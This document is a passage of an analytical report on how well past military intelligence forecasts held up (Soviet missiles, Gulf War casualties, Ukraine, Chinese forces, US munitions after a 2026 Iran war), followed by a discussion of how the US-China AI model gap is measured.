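That August the agencies admitted in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any launch site outside the test range, but they still offered three possible Soviet programs. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo, the Army and Navy expected 50 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. Even the lowest figure was 12 times too high. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that the failure to find missiles was important evidence, and that dismissing it led to overestimates. He was right, but proving it required photographs of most of the country.

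Corona was the first American spy satellite program. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. By September 1961, American intelligence agencies had found that many suspected sites held no missiles, and they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, had also reported that Premier Nikita Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted about missiles.

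The CIA explained its mistake to the White House that month in a memorandum from General Cabell, its acting director. Its analysts had assumed the Soviets were steadily deploying their first intercontinental missile. They now believed Soviet leaders had found it too cumbersome and had deployed only a few while developing a better one. The Soviets could have built many more, so the analysts had misjudged how many they would choose to build, as the Defense Intelligence Agency later did with China.

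The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that until January 1960 the Pentagon told Congress how many missiles the Soviets could deploy, rather than how many they probably would. The highest estimates came from the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger American missile program. The United States put its first intercontinental missile into service in September 1959 and never had fewer such missiles than the Soviets.

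The same agencies did well on shorter-range missiles. In February 1960 they forecast that the Soviets would have 250 launchers by mid-1961 for missiles with ranges of 700 to 1,100 nautical miles. Their September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, put the number at 250 to 300, with about 200 launch pads firmly identified. The forecast was therefore 0.8 to 1.0 times the later estimate. The analysts had evidence of these missiles' production, training and deployment, so they had less need to guess what Soviet leaders wanted.

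### The Gulf War of 1991

In the months before the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, officials and scholars forecast how many Americans would be killed or wounded. The official count was 148 killed in action and 467 wounded, or 615 in all. Another 235 died from accidents and other non-hostile causes. The forecasts in the table come mainly from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

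| Forecaster | Date | Forecast of US killed and wounded | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, according to press reports | September 1990 | 20,000 to 30,000 | 33 to 49 |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | November 1990 | 4,000 to 10,000 | 7 to 16 |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings | December 1990 | 3,000 to 16,000 | 5 to 26 |
| Trevor Dupuy, retired Army colonel | December 1990 | 3,337 | 5 |
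| Central Command's medical staff | December 1990 | 20,000 | 33 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | January 1991 | fewer than 1,000 killed | at most 7, for deaths |

Epstein and Dupuy each made their forecasts with their own computer model, and the first Pentagon figures reportedly came from wargame software. Posen based his on casualty rates in Normandy in 1944 and in the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Mearsheimer compared the quality of the two armies without using a model and concluded that the Iraqis would lose within a week.

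Part of the error came from the troop counts. Dupuy's team credited Iraq with 480,000 soldiers in and near Kuwait, slightly more than the 435,000 it gave the American-led coalition. A later US Air Force survey put the Iraqi total lower, at about 336,000, because units were short of men and many soldiers were on leave. Desertion and casualties during 38 days of bombing left 200,000 to 220,000 Iraqi soldiers to face about 540,000 coalition troops, roughly two and a half times as many, according to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016).

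The forecasters also expected the Iraqis to fight harder. When the Los Angeles Times asked Epstein about his forecast in *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991), he replied that the Iraqis had not resisted: "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." His reply added a condition to the forecast after the fact. Whether the Iraqis would fight was among the most important things a forecaster had to judge, and a model that assumes the answer leaves out much of what determines casualties.

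Some of the official error may have come from a change of plan. The early figures probably assumed a frontal attack by one Army corps, but the Bush administration approved a flanking attack by two, partly out of concern about losses. If so, the forecasts helped prompt a change that reduced casualties. The change can't explain the whole error, because in mid-February, long after it was made, the Army's personnel command was still forecasting 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat.

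Predictions of who would win Desert Storm held up much better than the numerical forecasts. Michael O'Hanlon wrote in Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* (2003) that nearly all the scholars had overestimated American losses but had correctly expected a short, decisive war. Army planners expected it to last six months, according to Anderson's *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020). Dupuy forecast 42 days, about as long as it lasted.

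### Ukraine in 2022

In late 2021, American intelligence agencies detected Russian preparations to attack Ukraine and said so publicly. They were right about Moscow's decision, usually the hardest thing to predict, but they and many outside experts were wrong about how the war would go. Some officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, and prominent analysts predicted that Russia would win within weeks. Instead, Russian troops withdrew from around Kyiv after about five weeks, and the two countries were still fighting two and a half years later.

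In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for CSIS, Cohen and O'Brien (2024) argue that analysts greatly overestimated Russian forces, dismissed Ukraine's ability to resist and stated both judgments with too much certainty. Russia's modern weapons and professional soldiers had impressed the analysts, but Cohen and O'Brien reply that if those always beat motivation, the United States would have done better in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

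They also think the forecast did harm. Some analysts had argued for years against giving Ukraine major weapons because they expected a war to end before the weapons could matter. If Western governments had followed that advice completely, Ukraine might have fallen quickly and the forecast would have looked accurate.

A CNAS commentary (2022) partly defends the analysts. Russia's first plan departed from Russian doctrine, past exercises and basic principles such as having a single commander, so anyone who had studied how the Russian army said it would fight was forecasting a different war. Officers had also falsified reports, so Russian leaders may have misjudged their army too. Analysts therefore could not have foreseen everything, but corruption and poor command are part of military power, and an assessment that leaves them out will overrate any army that suffers from them. China's recent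 purges have uncovered the same kind of false reporting.

*Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), a reply published in The National Interest, argues that wars are inherently hard to predict, from how they start to how they end. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that analysts were too certain. If wars are so hard to predict, analysts should have given Ukraine a substantial chance of holding out. The original study has the same weakness as Chang and Dotson's, because its authors knew the result when they chose which judgments to examine. It can show that influential people were badly wrong, but not how accurate the whole profession was.

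### The Iran war and American missile stocks

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and the main American air and missile campaign lasted 39 days. The number of missiles the campaign used is its most useful result for judging assessments of Taiwan.

Forecasts about the stocks varied widely. On March 2 President Trump wrote that the country had a "virtually unlimited supply" of certain munitions, as quoted in Guessing Headlights' *CSIS Says US Burned Through 80% of THAAD Interceptor Missiles*. Two weeks later the Payne Institute estimated that American forces had already fired more than 6,000 munitions, including nearly 46 percent of their ground-launched ATACMS and Precision Strike Missiles and nearly 40 percent of their THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles. At that rate, according to Small Wars Journal's *Magazine depth* (2026), all three would run out within a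 month. In its *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*, CSIS expected no stock to reach zero but warned of greater risks in the western Pacific.

CSIS was right. The Payne forecast held only if the rate stayed constant, and it evidently did not.

| Munition | Stock before the war | Used in the war | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot interceptors (newest type) | 2,330 | 1,060 to 1,430 | 45 to 61% |
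| THAAD interceptors | 360 | up to 290 | up to 81% |
| JASSM cruise missiles | 4,400 | more than 1,100 | over 25% |
| Precision Strike Missiles | 90 | 40 to 70 | 44 to 78% |

The figures are estimates that the Libertarian Institute (2026) and Small Wars Journal (2026) took largely from CSIS. The Jerusalem Post reported that, according to CNN's sources, the CSIS numbers closely matched the Pentagon's classified ones. But a later CSIS analysis, described by Army Times, put the remaining THAAD interceptors at 234 to 278, while the April figures had implied that as few as 70 might be left. If one think tank's counts of American weapons can differ that much within months, outsiders' counts of Chinese weapons should have wider margins of error than they usually do.

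The Iran war allows a partial check on the assumptions behind the CSIS wargame of a Taiwan invasion. The wargame assumed that the United States would have about 3,650 JASSM-ER missiles, the long-range version of the JASSM, in 2026. After the war, the total stock of JASSMs was about 3,300, and some of those may be the older, shorter-range version. The wargame's figure was therefore reasonable for February 2026 but too high by April. The comparison is not fully independent, since Mark Cancian worked on both the wargame and CSIS's studies of the missile stocks.

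American forces fired over 1,000 JASSMs in the first month of the war against Iran, or about 35 a day. In the wargame, American players fired 450 anti-ship missiles in the first week, about 64 a day. The game's higher rate may reflect how different the two wars would be, since Iran had no invasion fleet to sink before it reached a beach. The Iran war does support the designers' broader assumption that the United States would use scarce missiles much faster than it could replace them. A new JASSM takes about four years to deliver, and a Patriot interceptor about three and a half.

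Missile defense may be the larger problem. Firing two interceptors at each of China's roughly 1,300 medium-range ballistic missiles would take 2,600, more than all the newest Patriot interceptors the United States had before the Iran war. Later estimates put the remaining Patriots below 1,000. Other systems would also intercept missiles, and China would aim many of its missiles at Taiwan or keep them in reserve, but a study that assumed full American stocks now needs redoing.

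The Council on Foreign Relations drew a stronger conclusion in August. Its web summary of *Out of Ammo* (2026) says the American arsenal "no longer has the capacity to deter a Chinese attack against Taiwan." The report's executive summary is milder, calling the United States "increasingly ill-equipped to deter or defeat" China there. It argues that not enough submarines, fighters and advanced missiles can arrive within two years, and recommends buying many cheap drones and sensors instead.

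There is good evidence that stocks are depleted. The judgment about deterrence goes beyond that evidence, because deterrence also depends on what Chinese leaders believe about American forces and how much they want Taiwan. China had not attacked by early December 2026, but this neither confirms nor refutes the judgment, since Beijing may have other reasons to wait.

### Do larger forces win?

*Military Power* (Biddle, 2006) concludes that across many wars, standard measures of military capability, such as troop numbers and spending, predict results no better than a coin flip. Biddle argues that how armies fight matters more, because troops who can't use cover, spread out, coordinate infantry with tanks and artillery, and keep reserves die too quickly for their numbers to matter.

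He tested this theory with three case studies. In two, numbers and technology favored one side and skill the other. The German offensive of March 1918 broke through although conditions strongly favored the defenders, and the British attack near Caen in July 1944 failed although conditions favored the attackers. In the third, the 1991 Gulf War, both kinds of theory predicted the right winner. He then ran statistical tests on three databases of past wars and battles. Finally, he refought a 1991 tank battle in a Pentagon simulation, changing the weapons and tactics seven times. The results generally favored his theory over those based on material strength.

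Other tests also find that numbers predict victory weakly. Ludvík's *The Poverty of Statistics* examined nine wars between great powers over about 160 years. The side that spent more before the war won six, and the side with the larger peacetime army won only four. Nine cases prove little, since tossing a coin nine times gives six or more heads about a quarter of the time. The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010) describes Michael Beckley's study of 381 battles, which found that income per person predicted the winner best. Income per person also reflects the quality of equipment and training, so the finding suggests that China's growth since the 1990s has improved both its soldiers and its weapons.

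Biddle himself raises a good reason to discount the coin-flip result. When one side is obviously stronger, the weaker one often gives way, so the wars that happen are mostly those whose outcome looked uncertain. Numbers could therefore matter a great deal in peacetime bargaining and still predict the outcomes of wars badly. His theory also covers only fighting on land. A war over Taiwan would take place largely at sea and in the air, where there is less cover and the number of missiles may matter more.

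Governments have better information than scholars, but they have not judged wars well either. Lindley and Schildkraut found that states that started wars won more than 70 percent of them before 1900 but only about a third since 1945. Some of those states may have had goals other than victory, but most leaders who choose war presumably expect to gain from it.

Combat models might do better than simple counts, but few have passed a real test. Two RAND analysts, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal, complained in 1991 that such models rested on a "base of sand." According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), nobody had found good evidence for the equations that many models use, or for the common rule that an attacker needs three times as many troops as the defender. Biddle found that forecasts based on skill and tactics had a poor record too,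 so replacing the counts with expert opinion about morale would not solve the problem.

The Dupuy Institute has a stake in this argument because it sells the alternative, models fitted to casualties in past battles. In *Predictions* (2017), it counts three successes out of three: the Gulf War, the 1995 intervention in Bosnia and the insurgency in Iraq. But the institute acknowledges in its own review of the Gulf War forecast that actual casualties fell below the lowest of its ranges, each of which allowed an error of 50 percent. Dupuy recalculated the losses after the war using better assumptions and came within about 20 percent, but a fit made after the result is known is much weaker evidence than a forecast. The model was still far more accurate than the Pentagon's, and Dupuy published his numbers where anyone could check them, which few military forecasters do.

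### Which parts failed

Counts went wrong mainly when analysts had not seen what they were counting. Their estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, which they inferred from what they thought the Soviet Union needed, were at least 35 times too high. They had evidence for the shorter-range missiles and counted those nearly correctly. The count of Iraqi soldiers was about 40 percent too high, a serious error but much smaller than the errors in the casualty forecasts.

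Judgments about technology had a mixed record. American critics expected advanced weapons to break down in the desert, but the weapons mostly worked. Russia did have modern equipment, but it did not bring the quick victory that analysts expected from it.

Analysts' largest errors about fighting concerned will and skill. They expected Iraqi soldiers to resist and Ukrainian soldiers to collapse, and they assumed that Russian commanders would follow a competent plan. Satellite photographs don't show will or skill, and RAND's scorecards and the CSIS game mostly took both as given in a Taiwan war.

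## Whether US analysts lean towards underestimating China

American forecasters overestimated the Iraqi and Russian armies and underestimated Ukraine's. Several senior officers have argued that errors about China's strength, by contrast, are nearly always underestimates.

### The case that estimates run low

In 2009 Admiral Willard of the Pacific Command told reporters that China had "exceeded most of our intelligence estimates" every year for about a decade, according to The Washington Times' *China estimate war* (2009). The office of the Director of National Intelligence called the controversy "overblown" and listed testimony since 1996 in which intelligence chiefs told Congress that China was modernizing its forces. The testimony shows that they recognized the buildup, but Willard's complaint was about its speed.

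Vice Admiral Dorsett made a similar complaint in 2011, and Lieutenant General Hinote repeated it in a November 2021 interview with The Washington Times. Hinote said that China was the only country he could remember that "consistently accelerates faster than we estimate," and added, "The Soviets didn't do that." That is certainly true of the missile gap. He was speaking hours after the Pentagon had raised its projection of China's warheads to 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon's count of existing warheads, which passed 400 a year later, is better evidence for his claim, because a raised projection shows only that analysts have changed their minds.

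General Anthony Cotton made the strongest claim. As head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, he told senators in March 2025 that "China has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made." Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official, quotes him in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* to argue that the Pentagon's estimates are still too low. Schneider doesn't believe the latest report's finding that warhead production slowed in 2024, and cites satellite images of upgrades at Chinese warhead plants. He also notes that the Federation of American Scientists thought early in 2025 that China had about 30 loaded missile silos, while the Pentagon's December report put the number above 100, a difference of at least 70 missiles that would need at least 70 more warheads.

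The silo argument is weak because it compares two organizations' counts. FAS still sees no widespread loading, so the gap mostly reflects their disagreement about the evidence. China could also have made the warheads earlier and stored them. The factory upgrades are better evidence, but only of future output. Schneider suggests that Chinese disinformation, "deep state" thinking or both explain the Pentagon's figure, but gives no example of either.

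Some forecasts on this side are very high. Schneider cites the China specialist Richard Fisher, who thinks China could have 6,328 to 8,260 warheads by 2035. Reaching even the lower number would require more than 600 new warheads a year, about six times China's fastest recent pace. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that China might reach parity with the United States in four or five years. In 2021 he had co-written an estimate that China had enough plutonium for 860 to 1,300 warheads, so he must now either expect a lot of new production or mean something less than equal stockpiles. President Trump said parity was five years away in the fall of 2025 and up to ten years away in November 2026.

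### The case that estimates run high

Kristensen (2006) cited the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA's) bad forecasts of 1984 as a reason to doubt a newer forecast, that the number of Chinese warheads able to hit the United States would grow several-fold by 2015. He was right, and a few years later he reported in *Chinese Nuclear Modernization* that the build-up was going more slowly than agencies had predicted under President George W. Bush. In 2019 he relied on the same record to doubt that China would double its stockpile, and he was wrong.

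A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts most of the Pentagon's facts but disputes their importance, arguing that China threatened American dominance in East Asia and not America itself. That is a judgment about interests, which military data can't settle. But the commentary also observed that Beijing had done little to acquire an aircraft carrier, and China commissioned its first in 2012.

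Beijing rejects the Pentagon reports. It called the edition that Cato discussed a "gross distortion of the facts." In December 2024, Kuramitsu reports, a Defense Ministry spokesman urged the United States to "stop fabricating false narratives," but he gave no warhead count to compare with the Pentagon's.

### What the forecasts show

Chang and Dotson took a third position, that there was no universal trend, but they looked at only four weapons. The table covers a wider set of forecasts, which gives a clearer picture. In it, "too high" refers to forecast numbers, and "too soon" and "too late" refer to forecast dates.

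| Subject | Forecasts made by 2001 | Forecasts made since |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads and long-range missiles | Too high | Mostly too low where checkable; several still open |
| Short-range ballistic missiles | Accuracy underrated (1999) | Too low (2003), about right (2015) |
| Cruise missiles | – | Probably too high (2015) |
| J-20 fighter | About two years too soon | Seven years too soon to three years too late |
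| Submarines | – | Yuan missed (2003), Type 094 too late (2003), Type 096 too soon (2023) |
| Surface ships | – | Fleet probably slightly too high, the carrier Fujian a year too soon |
| Military spending | – | Growth about right (2002) |

The period matters most for nuclear forces, which US analysts first overestimated and later underestimated. The direction of error reversed at a different time for other weapons. Around 2000, analysts overestimated how many nuclear missiles China would have and underestimated its short-range missiles opposite Taiwan. After 2001, the direction of error depends more on the kind of weapon than on the period. Forecasts of ships have tended to be slightly too high in the same years that forecasts of warheads were too low.

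US analysts can appear to underestimate or overestimate China, depending on which cases are chosen. Starting from warheads since 2019, hypersonic missiles and the Yuan submarine gives underestimates, while starting from the DIA's old forecasts gives overestimates. The delayed Type 096 submarine seldom comes up in either argument. Kuramitsu notes that the Pentagon moved its forecast for the start of construction from the early 2020s to the mid-2020s between one edition of its report and the next.

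General Cotton's claim that China has outpaced every estimate is therefore false for the published ones. It is false even if he meant only nuclear forces, since the Type 096 is a nuclear missile submarine and China has not passed the 700-warhead maximum that the Pentagon projected in 2021 for 2027. Three months before he spoke, a senior defense official told reporters that China's nuclear growth was "pretty well consistent" with the previous three years of reports. China did outpace the 2019 and 2020 forecasts that its stockpile would double in a decade, and Cotton may have had those in mind. He may also have meant secret estimates, which outsiders cannot check.

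A 2024 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, where Schneider works, argues that if the Pentagon's warhead counts for 2022 and 2023 are right, then "all previous DoD reports were underestimates." This doesn't follow, because China could have had 210 warheads in 2019 and built enough to reach 400 by 2022. The 2020 report's count probably was too low, but the evidence for that is the higher count FAS made at the time.

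### Causes of error

Secrecy is the most obvious cause. In December 2000 the Office of Net Assessment reported that the Pentagon could not predict the outcome of a war between China and Taiwan because of major "intelligence gaps," according to The Washington Times (2001). Secrecy can make estimates too low or too high. It hid the Yuan submarine, but it also allowed a Georgetown project to speculate that China had 3,000 warheads in its tunnels. Deception more clearly leads to underestimates. Chinese diplomats condemned weapons in space while the PLA was testing one, and Chang and Dotson think this may have misled observers without access to secret intelligence.

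Old views of China's arms industry caused some of the underestimates. In 2001 Newman and Whitelaw described "a decrepit industrial base and a risk-averse socialist bureaucracy" in *China*, an article for U.S. News & World Report. Chang and Dotson quote the passage as an example of what most people then believed. They argue that analysts missed how much Chinese factories would learn from entering world markets, though the doubts about jet engines proved justified. They cite Cynthia Grabo, a longtime DIA analyst, on why such views change slowly. She thought officials' reluctance to report new and unwelcome developments could delay the acceptance of evidence by months or even years.

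Some US estimates were too high despite low opinions of Chinese industry. The same U.S. News article cited a Pentagon estimate that China could build as many as 1,000 ballistic missiles a year for the next decade, or about 10,000. In 2018 the Pentagon counted at most 1,500 short- and medium-range ones. The article also reported that as many as 650 missiles might face Taiwan. That was too low, since China had more than 1,000 short-range missiles by 2010.

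Some errors came from assuming that Chinese leaders reason as Americans would. The DIA made this mistake when it assumed they wanted a nuclear force large enough to survive an attack. The same kind of assumption can also produce underestimates. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers towards Taiwan in response to Chinese military exercises. Americans saw this as defending a friend, but according to Chang and Dotson it humiliated the PLA's commanders, who sped up work on weapons that could keep American forces away, probably including the DF-21D anti-ship missile. Kenneth Lieberthal of Brookings described another version of the error to The Christian Science Monitor in 2011, saying that analysts tend to assume a Chinese crew will get as much out of a missile or radar as an American crew would, although the Americans have used theirs in combat.

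Analysts also extend past trends even when China's policy is changing. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, argues that intelligence analysts do quite well when they project current trends forward but struggle when those trends break. The clearest instance is the Pentagon's 2020 forecast that China's nuclear stockpile would at least double in a decade. China began digging the first of three new fields of missile silos that same year.

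The evidence that analysts neglected Chinese-language sources is weaker. Chang and Dotson blame a shortage of analysts who can read Chinese and have security clearances, and they think closer reading of technical journals could have corrected some errors. But a lack of translators wasn't the problem in the J-20's case. In June 2008 a US Army intelligence unit reported on a Chinese magazine article that expected the fighter's final technical requirements by 2010 and the preparations for fitting it out by 2015. That schedule fits the aircraft's entry into service in 2017 better than the 2020 date Defense Secretary Gates gave a year later. The agencies may have had good reasons to discount a magazine article.

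The last cause is the interests of agencies, sponsors and Congress. Around 2000 Congress ordered a secret study of China's future military power, and the National Intelligence Council, a senior group of analysts under the CIA director, hired RAND to do it. RAND's work was heading towards the conclusion that China was a growing power but no match for the United States in the near future. On June 8, 2001, officials dropped RAND, telling it that it was not doing the job adequately. Newman and Whitelaw learned that the council had earlier pressed RAND to invite particular hard-liners to its conferences. "They're cooking the books," one analyst told them. A senior intelligence official denied that the council wanted a predetermined result.

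This is the best-documented case of pressure for a more alarming answer, although the accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom had just lost a contract. Such pressure had already worked in 1998, when a commission under Donald Rumsfeld reported that the missile threat to the United States was more serious than the CIA thought, and the CIA then raised its own estimate.

### The CIA's outside panel

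Congress suspected the CIA of playing China down. In 1999 the House intelligence committee told the agency to expose its China analysts to "contrary thinking," and Senator Richard Shelby, a Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, pushed for a panel of outsiders to review their work. The panel had twelve members and was led by John Tilelli, a retired general who had commanded American forces in Korea. Its members included the scholars Aaron Friedberg, Stephen Rosen and Arthur Waldron and the former ambassador James Lilley.

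The panel delivered its report in July 2001. The report is secret, so the public knows it only from what officials and people close to the panel told reporters. According to The Washington Times, the panel found that the CIA had an "institutional predisposition" to play down or misread the security problems China posed, and that its analysts had "overreached" in many misleading assessments. CIA sources said the director, George Tenet, had tried and failed to get the panel to soften its findings. A spokesman denied any bias and said the analysts "call them as they see them." Other intelligence officials thought Congress was bullying them, and one called its behavior "very McCarthyesque."

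At least some of the panel's members had made up their minds beforehand. Lilley had argued in print two years earlier that the PLA was almost good enough to take on American forces near Taiwan. The panel's finding could still be right, and RAND's later ratings of the balance there suggest that the CIA's critics had a point about where the balance was heading.

The examples that reached the press are hard to score because none is a dated forecast of Chinese forces. The Washington Times reported that, among other failings, the CIA had misjudged Beijing's reaction after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001. It also reported that the agency had hired about 30 new China analysts and accepted only those who shared their seniors' benign view. These claims came from the newspaper's own sources, not necessarily from the panel. Five months later, the CIA published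 a dated forecast of the number of Chinese warheads aimed mainly at the United States, and it was too high. The agency may have underestimated China's hostility while overestimating its missiles, or the criticism may have led it to raise its numbers.

### How well calibrated intelligence forecasts are

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration is different from leaning high or low, since a forecaster can be far too sure of both high and low estimates. But it affects how much weight a forecast deserves, and researchers have measured it on a much larger scale than they have measured bias about China.

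Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts judged what had happened. Of the forecasts, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The average *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, was 0.074, where zero is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25.

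The Canadian analysts were too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes replaced each 75 percent with 90 percent, and made similar changes along the scale, the average calibration error fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They had left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were ambiguous, but including these raised the Brier score only to 0.090. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found the forecasts well calibrated but too cautious.

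*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives nearly the opposite result for a different group. It covers 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments in surveys at defense colleges. Statements they thought 90 percent likely were true about 57 percent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274.

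The officials also tended to believe whatever statement they were given. Half might be asked whether the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half whether ISIS had killed more. The two average probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110. The author links this to threat inflation. With China, the same tendency could lead to overestimates or underestimates, because an official can be too ready to believe that a fighter will arrive by 2015 or that China will have none in 2020.

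The Canadian forecasts came from specialists whose managers reviewed every judgment, while the officials answered survey questions quickly, from intuition. A general's remark to a reporter is probably closer to a survey answer than to a reviewed report, which is a reason to discount sweeping statements that China beats every estimate.

American evidence is sparser. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market, where officials bet on outcomes. The reports used words such as "likely," so experienced analysts had to convert these into probabilities. A reply, *Too soon to tell*, showed that the probabilities closely tracked the analysts' own opinions, so it is doubtful that they reflected what the reports meant. Nicholas Miller's study of 199 US judgments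 about the spread of nuclear weapons found that they were overconfident at first but improved over time.

None of these studies tests forecasts about China's forces, and most of the forecasts they do test look ahead a year or less. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined expert forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Accuracy fell faster, as the forecasts reached further ahead, on subjects where expertise gave no advantage. A China specialist's forecast for 2035 may therefore be quite useful on some subjects and of very little use on others.

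Few intelligence agencies keep the records needed to tell whether their analysts lean towards underestimating China. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organizations don't track their accuracy, and that forecasts become much less accurate when readers have to guess what words like "likely" mean. Decades earlier, Abbot Smith admitted in a once-secret CIA article, *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, that when trainees asked how accurate the estimates were, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing." The Pentagon projected that China would have 1,000 warheads by 2030 but didn't give a probability. If China ends the decade with 700, nobody will be able to tell whether the analysts had been nearly certain of the projection or had thought it only slightly more likely than not.

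## Claims about the US-China AI gap and how they have held up

Claims about the AI race, like claims about the military balance, include estimates ("Chinese models are eight months behind"), projections ("China will lead by 2030") and verdicts ("China has caught up"). In 2026, published estimates of the gap ranged from a couple of weeks to a year. Much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

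### How to measure a gap in months

The usual way to measure the gap is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and find the date when an American model first did as well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and works out how long ago the leading American model was at that level, counting scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It was longest, at 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and it was never shorter than four months.

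On December 1, 2025, for example, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, scored 145.3. American models passed that level between late March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 144, and April 16, when o3 came out. The gap on December 1 was therefore seven and a half to a little over eight months.

The two answers differ because an analyst has to choose which American model to compare with a Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that counting from the nearest American model below the Chinese one makes the gap too long, while counting from the nearest one above makes it too short. The blogger prefers to draw a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This method treats both countries alike, but it hides a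 sudden jump by either.

The gap also grows by a day every day, even when nobody releases anything, until a better Chinese model appears and the gap drops at once. A measurement taken on the day of a big Chinese release will nearly always show a smaller gap than one taken a week earlier.

Scores have margins of error too, and Qwen3-Max's range is wide, from 139.8 to 153.2. If its true score was 139.8, OpenAI's o1 had passed it in December 2024, and the gap was almost a year. If it was 153.2, only Gemini 3 Pro was ahead, and Google had released it 13 days earlier. Most leading models have narrower ranges, but few are narrow enough to justify stating a gap to the nearest month.

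### Different tests, different gaps

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, gave the clearest demonstration that the choice of test matters when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). On the results DeepSeek published, the model was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

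CAISI rated models with a method borrowed from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fitted this formula to the results and rated the models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and the American GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

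The rating averages over very different results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Expert-level science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Competition mathematics (2025 problems) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

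Anyone who looked only at science and mathematics would conclude that DeepSeek had passed an American model two months older. Those tests are also poor at showing a gap, since a model cannot score more than 100 percent. The three tests with the largest gaps include the two that CAISI describes as held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. (The hacking figure for DeepSeek is partly an extrapolation from a sample of the tasks.)

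CAISI's eight-month figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's published results, because CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing any results, while DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also has a stake, since one of its jobs is to advance American leadership in AI, but it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on one science test.

### Unreleased models, copying and compute

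All of these measurements compare models that the public can use. American companies often hold a model for months before releasing it, so the gap between what the two countries have built may be longer. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* (2026), a forum comment, compares Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. Kimi scored 54 on one public index and Claude scored 53, which suggests a gap under two months. But Anthropic was already running a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and the commenter thought that counting it would lengthen the gap to about six months. This adjustment is a guess, and outsiders can't easily improve on it because they don't know what Chinese companies are holding back either.

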